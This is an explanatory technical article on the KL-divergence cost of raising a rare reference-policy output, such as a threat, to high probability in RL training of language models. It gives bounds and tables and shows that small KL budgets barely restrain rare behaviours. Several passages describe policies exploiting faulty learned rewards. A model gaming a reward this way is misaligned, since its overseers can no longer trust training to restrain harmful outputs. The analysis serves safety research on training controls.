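# The KL cost of making a rare output of a reference policy likely

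## Reference policies and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling outputs from it, scoring them with a reward, and making high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers often keep the model near a fixed earlier version of itself. They usually measure the distance from that version with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. One change that matters for safety is when an output that the earlier version almost never produced becomes common. The KL divergence needed for this change grows only with the logarithm of the output's rarity. For example, a one-in-a-million output can become as common as one likes with a KL divergence of at most about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million.

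### Policies, references and events

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A *policy*, written π, is the model's probability distribution over all outputs for a prompt. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is a second policy that stays fixed while π changes. It is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, just before reinforcement learning. Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook, that a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning can also be the reference policy.

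Because a prompt has so many possible responses, people usually care about how often a model produces a certain kind of response rather than the probability of any exact wording. An *event*, A, is a set of outputs that share a property, such as all responses that contain a threat. It can be as small as a single output, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members. Let ε be the probability of A under π_ref, and p its probability under π.

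### Why developers anchor the policy

The standard reason for staying near a reference policy concerns the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied reinforcement learning to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on tasks for which no formula defines success. Human labelers saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its score served as the reward. This procedure is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

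The first batch of continuations came from the original model, so the reward model learned human judgements only of text typical of that model. Once the policy moves away from such text, the reward model scores outputs unlike any it was fitted on, and some of those scores will be too high. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable whether or not the score is right, so it tends to find these errors. Ziegler and colleagues added a KL penalty partly to keep the policy from going "too far from the range where r is valid", where r is the learned reward. When they used an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, policies that moved further from the original model scored higher but wrote less natural text.

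Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty because it favours varied outputs and because, in their style tasks, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When the policy's outputs move outside the range where the reward model is reliable, another remedy is to collect fresh human labels on those outputs and refit the reward model. They found this important for summarisation but not for the simpler style tasks.

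### KL divergence, worked by hand

For a single output y, the *log-ratio* is ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is positive if training has made the output more probable and negative if training has made it less so. The KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio over outputs drawn from π:

KL(π||π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), summed over all outputs y.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. If an output's log-ratio is one nat, the output is e ≈ 2.72 times as likely under π as under the reference policy.

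A toy model has three possible outputs. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and training shifts these to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

| Output | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio | Log-ratio (nats) | Trained probability × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.816 | −0.203 | −0.081 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.816 | −0.203 | −0.081 |
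| Third | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.303 | 0.461 |

The last column adds up to 0.298 nats, or 0.43 bits. If the third output is the only threat among the three, the event "threat" has ε = 0.02 and p = 0.20, so this divergence corresponds to a tenfold rise in the probability of a threat. Individual log-ratios can be negative, as two of them are here, but their average under π is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

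KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two policies in the example averages the opposite log-ratios over the reference's outputs and gives 0.153 nats instead of 0.298. If training eliminates the third output and leaves the other two at 0.50 each, KL(π||π_ref) is only 0.02 nats, but KL(π_ref||π) is infinite because the reference still produces an output that π never does. The trained policy comes first in every formula from here on. Authors disagree about which order to call "forward" and which "reverse", so it is safer to rely on the order of the symbols.

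With π first, the divergence is infinite if π gives any positive probability, however small, to an output that the reference never produces. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states that for the divergence to be finite, the policy must give zero probability wherever the reference does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that the base model gives every output some probability. This assumption is realistic for language models, because their final layer turns scores into probabilities greater than zero, but sampling methods that cut off improbable tokens break it. Without such a cutoff, making a rare output likely produces a large but finite divergence.

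A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence by sampling responses from π, computing the log-probability of each under π and the reference policy, and averaging the differences. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the divergence also adds up token by token.

### Penalty, budget and controller

The anchor comes in two forms. In the first, a *KL penalty* β sets how much reward to subtract for each nat:

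maximise (expected reward) − β · KL(π||π_ref).

In the second, a *KL budget* δ sets a limit:

maximise (expected reward) subject to KL(π||π_ref) ≤ δ.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes β as a price on movement away from the reference, whereas a budget limits that movement directly. With ideal optimisation, the two forms lead to the same policies, because every budget that actually constrains the policy corresponds to some β. With a budget, the developer knows the distance beforehand, while under a penalty it depends on how much reward the policy can gain by moving. The size of β also means little without the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. In the toy example, β = 0.1 would subtract 0.03 from the expected reward.

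Most systems use the penalty form. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the log-ratio from the reward of each sampled output, which on average subtracts β · KL(π||π_ref). Token-level versions apply each token's share of the penalty at that token, while the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

When Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. They therefore used an *adaptive KL controller*, which adjusts β during training to reach a target KL. At each update it computes the relative error, (current KL − target)/target, clips it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × the clipped error. In one experiment with 24-token continuations, the target was 8 nats. With that target,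 a current KL of 7 nats lowers β by 1.25%. A current KL of 10 nats gives a relative error of 0.25, which is clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. This is the largest change a single update can make, so doubling β takes at least about 35 updates. The controller thus uses a penalty to approximate a KL budget, but unlike a budget, it also relaxes the penalty when the policy is too close to the reference. PyTorch provides an implementation called *AdaptiveKLController*.

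### How far current training still uses the anchor

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still use a KL distance to a reference policy. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert describes a move away from the adaptive controller and back to small fixed values of β, or to no KL term at all.

The "no KL term" recipes come mostly from training on reasoning and the use of software tools. There the reward is often a check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Such a check can have loopholes, but it does not become invalid just because the policy has moved away from the reference, so the main argument for the anchor is weaker. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight language model, removes the KL term from its reasoning stage "to accelerate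 RL improvement". The same stage keeps mathematics and science problems that the previous model, GLM-4.7, solved rarely or never. Correct solutions to these problems are rare outputs, so a KL term would penalize exactly the change that the developers want. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. TMax, a recipe for terminal agents on which Lambert worked, also uses β = 0, chosen after tests in which a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

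Controlled comparisons show that the gain from dropping the penalty can be small. *AGPO* (2026) tried three values of β on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark with one attempt per problem was 77.2% with β = 0, 76.8% with β = 0.0005 and 76.3% with β = 0.001. However, performance with β = 0 declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

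Other experiments favour keeping some penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without one, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on writing database queries, compared β = 0 throughout with a schedule of 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. The schedule gave 2.09% better accuracy and kept the model's outputs varied for about twice as long. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses the model's own confidence as the reward and calls the penalty critical. This fits the original argument for the anchor, since nothing outside the model corrects such a reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in its training objective but varies its strength by domain, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

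A nonzero β does not guarantee that training restrains KL(π||π_ref), either. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) works out the gradients of common implementations, meaning the directions in which they push the model's parameters. Subtracting the sampled log-ratio from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives the right gradient. Putting the same log-ratio directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises, gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect.

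GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores several answers to one prompt against each other, puts a different estimate into the loss. For freshly sampled outputs, the average gradient of that estimate equals, at each token, the gradient of KL(π_ref||π), which takes the two policies in the opposite order. The order matters for rare outputs. Raising an output to a probability of 20% increases KL(π_ref||π) by about 0.22 nats whether the output started at one in a million or one in a billion. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a corrected estimate that removes this bias.

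Some recipes keep a KL term but measure it against a policy other than the starting model. *ReNCE* (2026) uses the adaptive controller with a target of 0.01 for the KL between a slightly older policy and the current one, with the older policy as the first argument. Such a term limits how fast the policy changes, but many small steps can still take it far from the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies training that periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. If each round with KL coefficient β runs to its optimum, round i ends at the same policy as training with a coefficient of β/i against the original reference.

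GLM-5 reintroduces something close to an anchor in its final training stage. To recover skills that the intermediate stages had eroded, this stage replaces the reward with the log-ratio between earlier checkpoints and the current model.

When β is zero and no such stage follows, developers at most monitor KL(π||π_ref). Lambert shows a run of this kind on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, in which the reward climbs over about a million episodes while the logged KL rises and then fluctuates. The KL may still stay modest. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that even without a penalty, reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to reach solutions close to the starting policy. This tendency does not limit how far the policy can move. The arithmetic of rare outputs still gives the distance a policy must have moved to make one common, even though the objective doesn't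 penalize the move.

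## The cost of raising a rare output, and what a budget buys

Suppose the reference policy produces a threat with probability ε, and training raises this probability to p. Many policies produce the threat with probability p, and their KL divergences from the reference differ because they can also change how often the other outputs appear. The KL cost of raising the threat's probability to p is the smallest of these divergences. It has an exact formula that depends only on ε and p.

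### From many outputs to two outcomes

The probability of an output y in A is the probability of A as a whole times the share of y among the outputs in A. Write π(y|A) for that share. Then π(y) = p · π(y|A) and π_ref(y) = ε · π_ref(y|A), so the log-ratio of y has two parts:

ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = ln(p/ε) + ln(π(y|A)/π_ref(y|A)).

For an output outside A, the same holds with 1−p and 1−ε in place of p and ε. Averaging the log-ratio over outputs drawn from π gives

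KL(π||π_ref) = kl(p||ε) + p · KL_A + (1−p) · KL_rest.

Here KL_A is the divergence between the two policies' shares within A, and KL_rest is the corresponding divergence for the outputs outside A. The remaining term,

kl(p||ε) = p · ln(p/ε) + (1−p) · ln((1−p)/(1−ε)),

is the *binary KL*: the divergence between two yes-or-no draws whose probabilities of yes are p and ε.

KL divergence is never negative, so every policy with π(A) = p has a divergence of at least kl(p||ε). This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which says that applying the same function to the outcomes of two distributions cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) state the general version in *Fano's inequality for random variables*. Here, the function records only whether an output belongs to A.

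In the toy model with three outputs, the threat's probability rose from 0.02 to 0.20 at a divergence of 0.298 nats. Merging the two harmless outputs into "not a threat" gives the same divergence, kl(0.20||0.02) = 0.298, because training shrank both by the same factor, from 0.49 to 0.40. If they had ended at 0.60 and 0.20, the threat would be just as likely, but the divergence would be 0.403 nats. The extra 0.105 nats comes entirely from the change in the harmless outputs' probabilities relative to each other.

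The policy with the lowest KL divergence therefore keeps the relative frequencies inside A and those outside A unchanged. It multiplies every probability inside A by p/ε and every probability outside A by (1−p)/(1−ε). With ε = 10⁻⁶ and p = 10%, each threatening output becomes 100,000 times as likely and every other output becomes 0.9 times as likely. The log-ratio is 11.51 for a tenth of the new policy's outputs and −0.105 for the rest, which averages to 1.06 nats.

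Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, prove the same reduction differently. They start from any policy (in their setting, any shifted data distribution) and replace the ratio π/π_ref with its average over A for outputs in A, and with its average over the rest for all other outputs. This leaves the probability of A unchanged and cannot increase the divergence. The argument holds for a class of divergences that includes KL.

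The policy with the lowest KL cost can be sampled using only the reference. With probability just under p, the sampler draws from the reference repeatedly until an output falls in A, then returns that output. Otherwise, it returns a single ordinary draw. The results can look natural in every respect except how often they contain a threat, because the policy produces the same threats as the reference, in the same relative proportions.

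Training rarely finds exactly this policy. Suppose that A has probability 10⁻⁶ and consists of a thousand equally likely wordings. Raising A to 10% gives a divergence of 1.06 nats if the wordings keep their proportions. If the policy puts the whole 10% on one wording, the divergence is 1.75 nats, the same as if A had consisted of that wording alone, with its reference probability of 10⁻⁹. The formula gives the minimum divergence, and a policy that has collapsed onto a few wordings will exceed it.

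### The cost of each probability

Separating the logarithms makes the binary KL easier to read:

kl(p||ε) = p · ln(1/ε) − h(p) + (1−p) · ln(1/(1−ε)),

where h(p) = −p · ln p − (1−p) · ln(1−p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no draw, a measure of how unpredictable the draw is. The entropy is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, its value at p = 50%. The term with 1/(1−ε) is smaller than about ε, so it is negligible for rare events. What remains is a fraction p of ln(1/ε), with a discount of at most 0.69 nats.

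For an event with reference probability ε = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/ε) is 13.82. Raising the event's probability to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 6.21 nats, which is half of ln(1/ε), or 6.91, less an entropy term of ln 2, or 0.69. The table gives the minimum divergence, in nats, for four reference probabilities.

| Reference probability ε | Raise to 1% | Raise to 10% | Raise to 50% | Raise to 90% | Raise to 100% |
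|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.014 | 0.37 | 2.76 | 5.89 | 6.91 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.082 | 1.06 | 6.21 | 12.11 | 13.82 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.151 | 1.75 | 9.67 | 18.33 | 20.72 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.220 | 2.44 | 13.12 | 24.54 | 27.63 |

If an event is a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, the KL divergence needed to raise it to a given probability increases by an amount proportional to that probability. The increase is 6.91 nats for certainty, 0.69 nats for a probability of 10%, and 0.07 nats for 1%.

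The last column gives ln(1/ε), the KL needed to make the event certain. No target probability p between ε and 1 requires more than this, because kl(p||ε) increases with p over that range. Since kl(p||ε) is also convex in p, reaching probability p requires at most p ln(1/ε). For example, a policy that produces the event in a tenth of its outputs needs at most a tenth of ln(1/ε).

The policy that makes A certain with a KL divergence of only ln(1/ε) is the reference conditioned on A. It drops every output outside A and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1/ε. The log-ratio is therefore ln(1/ε) for every output the policy can still produce, and so is its average, the KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) has a lemma with the same threshold for policies that maximise a reward under a limit on Rényi divergence, a family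 that includes KL as a limiting case. Let m be the reference probability of the set of outputs with the highest possible reward. Once the budget reaches ln(1/m), the limit no longer affects the result, and an optimal policy is the reference conditioned on that set.

What does the next bit of probability cost? Differentiating kl(p||ε) with respect to p gives

ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(ε/(1−ε)).

The quantity ln(p/(1−p)) is the *log-odds* of p, so the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to p is how far training has already shifted the event's log-odds. The derivative is zero at p = ε, so the first small increase adds very little. Doubling a one-in-a-million event to two in a million adds about 0.0000004 nats. For the same event, going from 0 to 1% adds 0.08 nats, from 49.5% to 50.5% adds 0.14, and from 99% to 100% adds 0.19. The derivative grows without limit as p approaches 1, but slowly enough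 that the total divergence stays finite. Over most of the range the derivative is nearly constant, so the divergence is close to proportional to p.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis*, apply this arithmetic to training on mathematics problems. A common method samples N solutions to a problem, keeps a correct one, and trains the model to prefer it to an incorrect one. If only one of the N samples was correct, 1/N is a natural estimate of ε. Raising the success rate on that problem to p then requires a KL divergence of roughly p · ln N − h(p). For a target of 90%, the exact minimum is 0.37 nats when N = 2 and 2.18 nats when N = 16. Rao and colleagues argue that shifts as large as the second make training unstable. Their method samples two solutions, and if both fail, the model rewrites one using the correct answer. On the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method averaged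 22.2 points over five benchmarks, against 20.7 for the 16-sample baseline.

The lower bound does not explain that gain by itself. It depends on how often the reference and the new policy solve a problem, not on where the training example came from. If the reference solves a problem one time in sixteen and the new policy solves it 90% of the time, the KL divergence on that problem is at least 2.18 nats, whatever the training method. A corrected solution that stays close to the model's own writing could reduce KL_A, the extra divergence within the set of correct solutions, but not the lower bound kl(p||ε).

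### What a budget buys

A developer who sets a KL budget δ needs the formula in reverse: given ε and δ, how high can p go? The answer is the largest p with kl(p||ε) ≤ δ. This equation has no simple closed solution, but a good bound takes one line. The entropy h(p) is at most ln 2 and the term with 1/(1−ε) is never negative, so kl(p||ε) ≥ p · ln(1/ε) − ln 2, and therefore

p ≤ (δ + ln 2)/ln(1/ε).

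Gerchinovitz and colleagues call this inequality folklore. Statisticians use it to prove versions of Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably any test can identify the true hypothesis among many.

For ε = 10⁻⁶ and a budget of one nat, the bound is 12.3%, while the exact maximum is 9.5%. With ten nats, the bound is 77.4% and the exact maximum is 76.3%. The bound is much looser for small budgets. With 0.01 nats, it is 5.1%, but the exact maximum is 0.16%. It is loose because it uses ln 2 for the entropy h(p) even when p is far below one half. Whenever the first bound is below one half, one can tighten it by evaluating h at that bound, using the result in place of ln 2, and repeating. In the one-nat example, this reduces the bound from 12.3% to 9.9% in the first round and 9.6% in the second.

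Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give variants. One replaces ln 2 with ln(2−ε), which helps only when ε is not small. Another, p ≤ 0.21 + 0.79ε + δ/ln(1/ε), has the right slope in δ but allows 28% in the one-nat example, so the folklore bound is better there.

The next table gives the exact maximum probability for several budgets.

| Reference probability ε | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 5 nats | 10 nats | 20 nats |
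|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.7% | 22.1% | 79.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41.1% | 76.3% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.7% | 5.9% | 26.9% | 51.6% | 97.1% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.5% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 38.6% | 74.4% |

One nat can raise an event with ε = 10⁻⁶ to a probability of 9.5%. It can raise an event a million times rarer, with ε = 10⁻¹², to 4.3%, nearly half that probability. The 8-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used in one of their experiments could raise a one-in-a-million continuation to about 63%.

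Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove that, for a fixed budget δ, the maximum p approaches δ/ln(1/ε) as ε goes to zero. In their proof, ε is small enough that the budget does not allow p = 1, so the best policy uses the whole budget and kl(p||ε) = δ. The maximum p must go to zero along with ε, since otherwise p · ln(1/ε) would eventually exceed the budget. As p goes to zero, so does h(p), and the equation reduces to p · ln(1/ε) ≈ δ.

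This approximation is rough at ordinary values of ε. For a budget of one nat, it gives 7.2% at ε = 10⁻⁶ and 3.6% at ε = 10⁻¹², both noticeably too low. Even at ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the true maximum is about 3% higher than the approximation, in relative terms. But the approximation does capture how the maximum depends on rarity. Squaring ε, say from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², doubles ln(1/ε) and so roughly halves the maximum probability.

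An example in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* uses this slow decline. A selector is given n random numbers. With probability c/ln n, for some constant c, it picks the largest, and otherwise it picks one at random. Random picking would choose the largest with probability 1/n, and the selector's information cost is exactly the binary KL with ε = 1/n. With c = 1 and a million numbers, the selector returns the largest about 7.2% of the time at a cost of 0.74 nats. As n grows, the cost approaches one nat. If the numbers come from a distribution with heavy enough tails, however, the average value of the pick grows without limit, because the largest number grows faster than the chance of picking it shrinks.

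The rate 1/ln(1/ε) is specific to KL. Under a limit on the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared ratios instead of logarithms, the reachable probability shrinks like the square root of ε, as Aigner-Horev and colleagues also show. In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) attribute the difference to the fact that KL restricts only the mean of the log-ratio, while good bounds on rare events need control of all its moments.

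The same inequality can also be solved for ε:

ε ≥ exp(−(KL + ln 2)/p).

Gerchinovitz and colleagues use this form in a short proof of Cramér's theorem, which describes how fast the probability of an unusual average shrinks as the sample grows. For a trained model, the same form uses the measured divergence to limit how rare a behaviour could have been in the reference. Suppose a policy now produces some behaviour in half of its responses to a prompt, and its divergence from the reference on that prompt is 3 nats. Then the reference must have produced the behaviour with a probability of at least 0.0006, or about once in 1,600 responses. A few thousand samples from the reference would probably have included the behaviour.

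Targets far below 1% require even less KL, and they can matter a great deal for a model that produces many outputs. When p is small but many times larger than ε, the KL cost is close to p · (ln(p/ε) − 1). Raising an event from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ requires about 0.000013 nats. In a billion outputs, the reference would produce the event an expected 0.001 times, which in practice means never, and the new policy would produce it about a thousand times. Raising an event from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ requires 0.006 nats. No one could detect such changes in a logged KL that fluctuates by even a hundredth of a nat, and a budget of one nat allows many of them. The 50% and 90% columns in the first table are therefore the wrong ones to use for harms where a single occurrence is serious.

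### The opposite direction

All these costs concern KL(π||π_ref). Reversing the order gives a very different price. The data-processing argument applies again, so the smallest KL(π_ref||π) among policies with π(A) = p is

kl(ε||p) = ε · ln(ε/p) + (1−ε) · ln((1−ε)/(1−p)).

As ε goes to zero, this divergence rises towards −ln(1−p) but never exceeds it. However rare the event was, raising its probability to 10% takes less than 0.11 nats in this direction, raising it to 50% takes less than 0.70, and raising it to 90% takes less than 2.31. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the corresponding values in the usual direction are 1.06, 6.21 and 12.11 nats.

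KL(π_ref||π) barely depends on how rare A was, because it averages over the reference's outputs and almost none of those are in A, so the large change in A's probability carries little weight. The average mainly reflects the drop in the probability of everything else, which is multiplied by about 1−p, where p is A's new probability. This factor is the same whether A's reference probability was one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Even an event with a reference probability of zero can reach 50% at a KL(π_ref||π) of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, although no finite budget allows this in the usual direction, KL(π||π_ref).

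The minimum KL(π_ref||π) needed to raise A to probability p is infinite only at p = 1, because π then gives zero probability to every output outside A. If A's reference probability ε is below one half, the minimum KL is the same in both directions at p = 1−ε. For ε = 10⁻⁶, KL(π_ref||π) is therefore the smaller of the two until A reaches a probability of 99.9999%.

Some common GRPO implementations have a gradient that follows KL(π_ref||π). A limit of one nat in that direction allows any rare event to reach a probability of about 63%. In the usual direction, KL(π||π_ref), the same limit allows 9.5% for ε = 10⁻⁶ and 4.3% for ε = 10⁻¹². A developer who reads "KL below one nat" in a training log therefore needs to know which divergence the log records before drawing any conclusion about rare outputs.

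### When the price binds

The KL needed to make an output likely grows only logarithmically with its rarity, but it does grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the KL term as a penalty the policy incurs when it gains reward by making likely the responses that were unlikely under the reference. Raising a one-in-a-trillion output to a given probability requires more KL than raising a one-in-a-thousand output to the same probability. With a budget of five nats, the first can reach 20% and the second 80%. Whether that difference is enough depends on the budget, on ε, and on how often one is willing to see the output.

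A budget of δ nats prevents an event with reference probability ε from becoming certain whenever δ < ln(1/ε). One nat is enough to prevent this for every event with a reference probability below 37%. Ten nats prevent it only for events rarer than one in 22,000, and twenty nats only for events rarer than one in 485 million. By this standard, budgets of a few nats do restrain rare outputs.

A developer worried about threats would usually want a much stricter standard, such as a guarantee that no more than 1% of outputs contain one. The formula then requires roughly ln(1/ε) ≥ (δ + h(0.01))/0.01. For the guarantee to hold with a budget of 0.01 nats, the reference probability of a threat must be below about one in 630. This limit falls to about one in six million for 0.1 nats, 10⁻⁴⁶ for one nat, and 10⁻⁴³⁷ for ten nats. The required rarity grows exponentially with the budget.

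Aigner-Horev and colleagues encounter the same problem in classification theory. The rare event is a classifier's mistake, and the question is how common mistakes can become if the data shift within a divergence limit. With KL, even a modest guarantee on shifted data requires an extremely small error rate on the original data. They suspect that the number of training examples needed may grow faster than any polynomial in the required accuracy, and leave the correct rate as an open problem.

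In language models, reference probabilities around 10⁻⁴⁶ belong to exact texts. For example, a 100-token response with a typical token probability of one third has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. A one-nat budget therefore prevents a policy from producing that exact text in more than 1% of its outputs. The budget gives no such protection against a behaviour that many texts share, because the behaviour's ε is the sum of their probabilities and can be dozens of orders of magnitude larger. The size of ε in practice has to be measured, but any behaviour that a developer could find by sampling a few million outputs is far too common for a one-nat budget to keep it below 1% of outputs.

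The KL cost also depends only on ε and p, so it is the same for a correct proof and a threat if those values match. Penalizing rarity alone may still help, since rare outputs that earn a high reward may earn it by mistake more often. Rao and colleagues had human experts recheck solutions that an automatic checker had accepted. On problems where two attempts were enough to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong, compared with 49% on problems that needed five to eight attempts. But the added penalty for rarer solutions is modest. Raising a solution's probability to 90% takes 0.37 nats if it starts at one in two and 1.56 nats if it starts at one in eight.

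*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" for a related reason. A budget limits how far the policy can move, and so how much damage a faulty reward can do, but the policy still maximises that reward within the budget. If the reward wrongly scores one rare kind of output above everything else, the policy that maximises it uses the entire budget to make that output more likely. In that case, the second table gives the actual outcome of ideal training, not just an upper limit.

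## Average log-ratio and worst-case ratio

A policy can make a one-in-a-million threat 100,000 times as likely with a KL divergence of only 1.06 nats, because KL averages the log-ratio over all the policy's outputs. A developer who fears one rare output may care more about the factor of 100,000 than about the average. A limit on that factor restricts rare outputs far more tightly than a limit on KL.

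### A ratio cap limits KL

The *worst-case ratio*, M, is the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) over all outputs y. Its logarithm, ln M, is the *max-divergence*. In the toy model with three outputs, the probability of the threat rose from 0.02 to 0.20, so M is 10. The max-divergence is therefore 2.303 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.298 nats.

The quantity has several names. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses "max-divergence", while quantum information theorists such as Regula, Lami and Datta (2025) write "max-relative entropy" in *Tight relations and equivalences between smooth relative entropies*. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) explain in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that it is the "worst-case regret" in data compression. If someone compresses the outputs of π with a code designed for π_ref,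 the max-divergence is the largest number of extra nats any single output can take.

A cap on the ratio of every output also applies to every event. If π(y) ≤ M · π_ref(y) for each output y in A, summing over A gives p ≤ Mε. With a cap of 100, a threat with probability one in a million under the reference policy can have probability at most one in 10,000 under π, however high its reward.

A ratio cap also limits KL. If no log-ratio exceeds ln M, their average cannot exceed ln M either, so

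KL(π||π_ref) ≤ ln M.

The average log-ratio equals the log of the worst-case ratio M only when every output that π can produce has the same ratio. In that case, π is the reference conditioned on an event of probability 1/M, which is the lowest-KL policy that makes that event certain.

Jain and Nayak (2011), in *Short proofs of the Quantum Substate Theorem*, point out that if the worst-case ratio is at most M, the reference is a mixture that draws from π with probability 1/M and from some other distribution otherwise. One can therefore sample from π by drawing an output y from the reference, keeping it with probability π(y)/(M · π_ref(y)), and otherwise drawing again. Each exact sample from π takes M draws on average.

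### A KL limit does not cap the ratio

A bound on the KL divergence, however, does not bound the worst-case ratio. The table shows how the ratio grows as an event becomes rarer, when the KL divergence is fixed at one nat and all of it comes from raising that event's probability.

| Reference probability ε | Highest probability p | Ratio p/ε | Max-divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 22.1% | 221 | 5.4 |
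| 10⁻⁶ | 9.5% | 95,000 | 11.5 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.9% | 59 million | 17.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.3% | 43 billion | 24.5 |
| 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.95% | 9.5 × 10⁴⁵ | 105.9 |

As ε shrinks, the reachable probability p falls much more slowly than ε, so the ratio p/ε grows without limit. No finite cap on this ratio therefore holds for all policies within one nat of the reference.

Any bound on the ratio that starts from KL must therefore involve ε. Let ε_min be the smallest reference probability of any output. No ratio can exceed 1/ε_min, because no probability exceeds 1. Applying the folklore bound from the previous section to the rarest output improves this to

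M ≤ (δ + ln 2)/(ε_min · ln(1/ε_min)),

provided ε_min is below 1/e. The improvement is small. With δ = 1 and ε_min = 10⁻⁴⁸, a plausible value for one exact text of 100 tokens, the bound drops from 10⁴⁸ to about 1.5 × 10⁴⁶.

The smallest probability also matters in robust reinforcement learning, where an agent must plan for every environment within a KL budget δ of a known model. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) bound the number of samples this planning needs. Their bounds depend on p_min, the smallest positive probability of any transition in the model. They also prove that once δ reaches ln(1/p_min), the agent must plan for the worst possible path, because an adversary can then make any possible transition certain.

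### What the average does bound

KL limits how often π produces outputs with a large log-ratio. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average a exceeds t with probability at most a/t.

Log-ratios can be negative, so the inequality needs a small correction. An output whose ratio x is below 1 lowers the average by π_ref(y) · x · ln(1/x). Since x · ln(1/x) never exceeds 1/e ≈ 0.37, and the reference probabilities sum to 1, negative log-ratios lower the average by at most 1/e in total. The positive log-ratios therefore contribute at most KL + 1/e, and

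Pr(log-ratio > t) ≤ (KL + 1/e)/t,

where the probability is over outputs drawn from π. For a policy at one nat, at most a tenth of the outputs can have a log-ratio above 13.7.

Jain, Radhakrishnan and Sen (2007), in *A theorem about relative entropy of quantum states*, prove a version of this bound in bits, with 1 in place of 1/e, and derive the *classical substate theorem* from it. Choose a small share η, and delete every output whose log-ratio exceeds (KL + 1/e)/η. Together these outputs have probability at most η under π. Then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which multiplies them by at most 1/(1−η). The new policy π′ differs from π by at most η in the probability of any event, and its ratio to the reference is at most

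exp((KL + 1/e)/η)/(1−η).

So every policy with finite KL is close to one with a capped ratio, but the cap can be very large. For KL = 10 and η = 0.1, it is about e¹⁰⁴, or 10⁴⁵. No policy can make a one-in-a-trillion event more than 10¹² times as likely, so this cap does not limit that event's probability. Imitating π′ by rejection sampling could take 10⁴⁵ draws from the reference.

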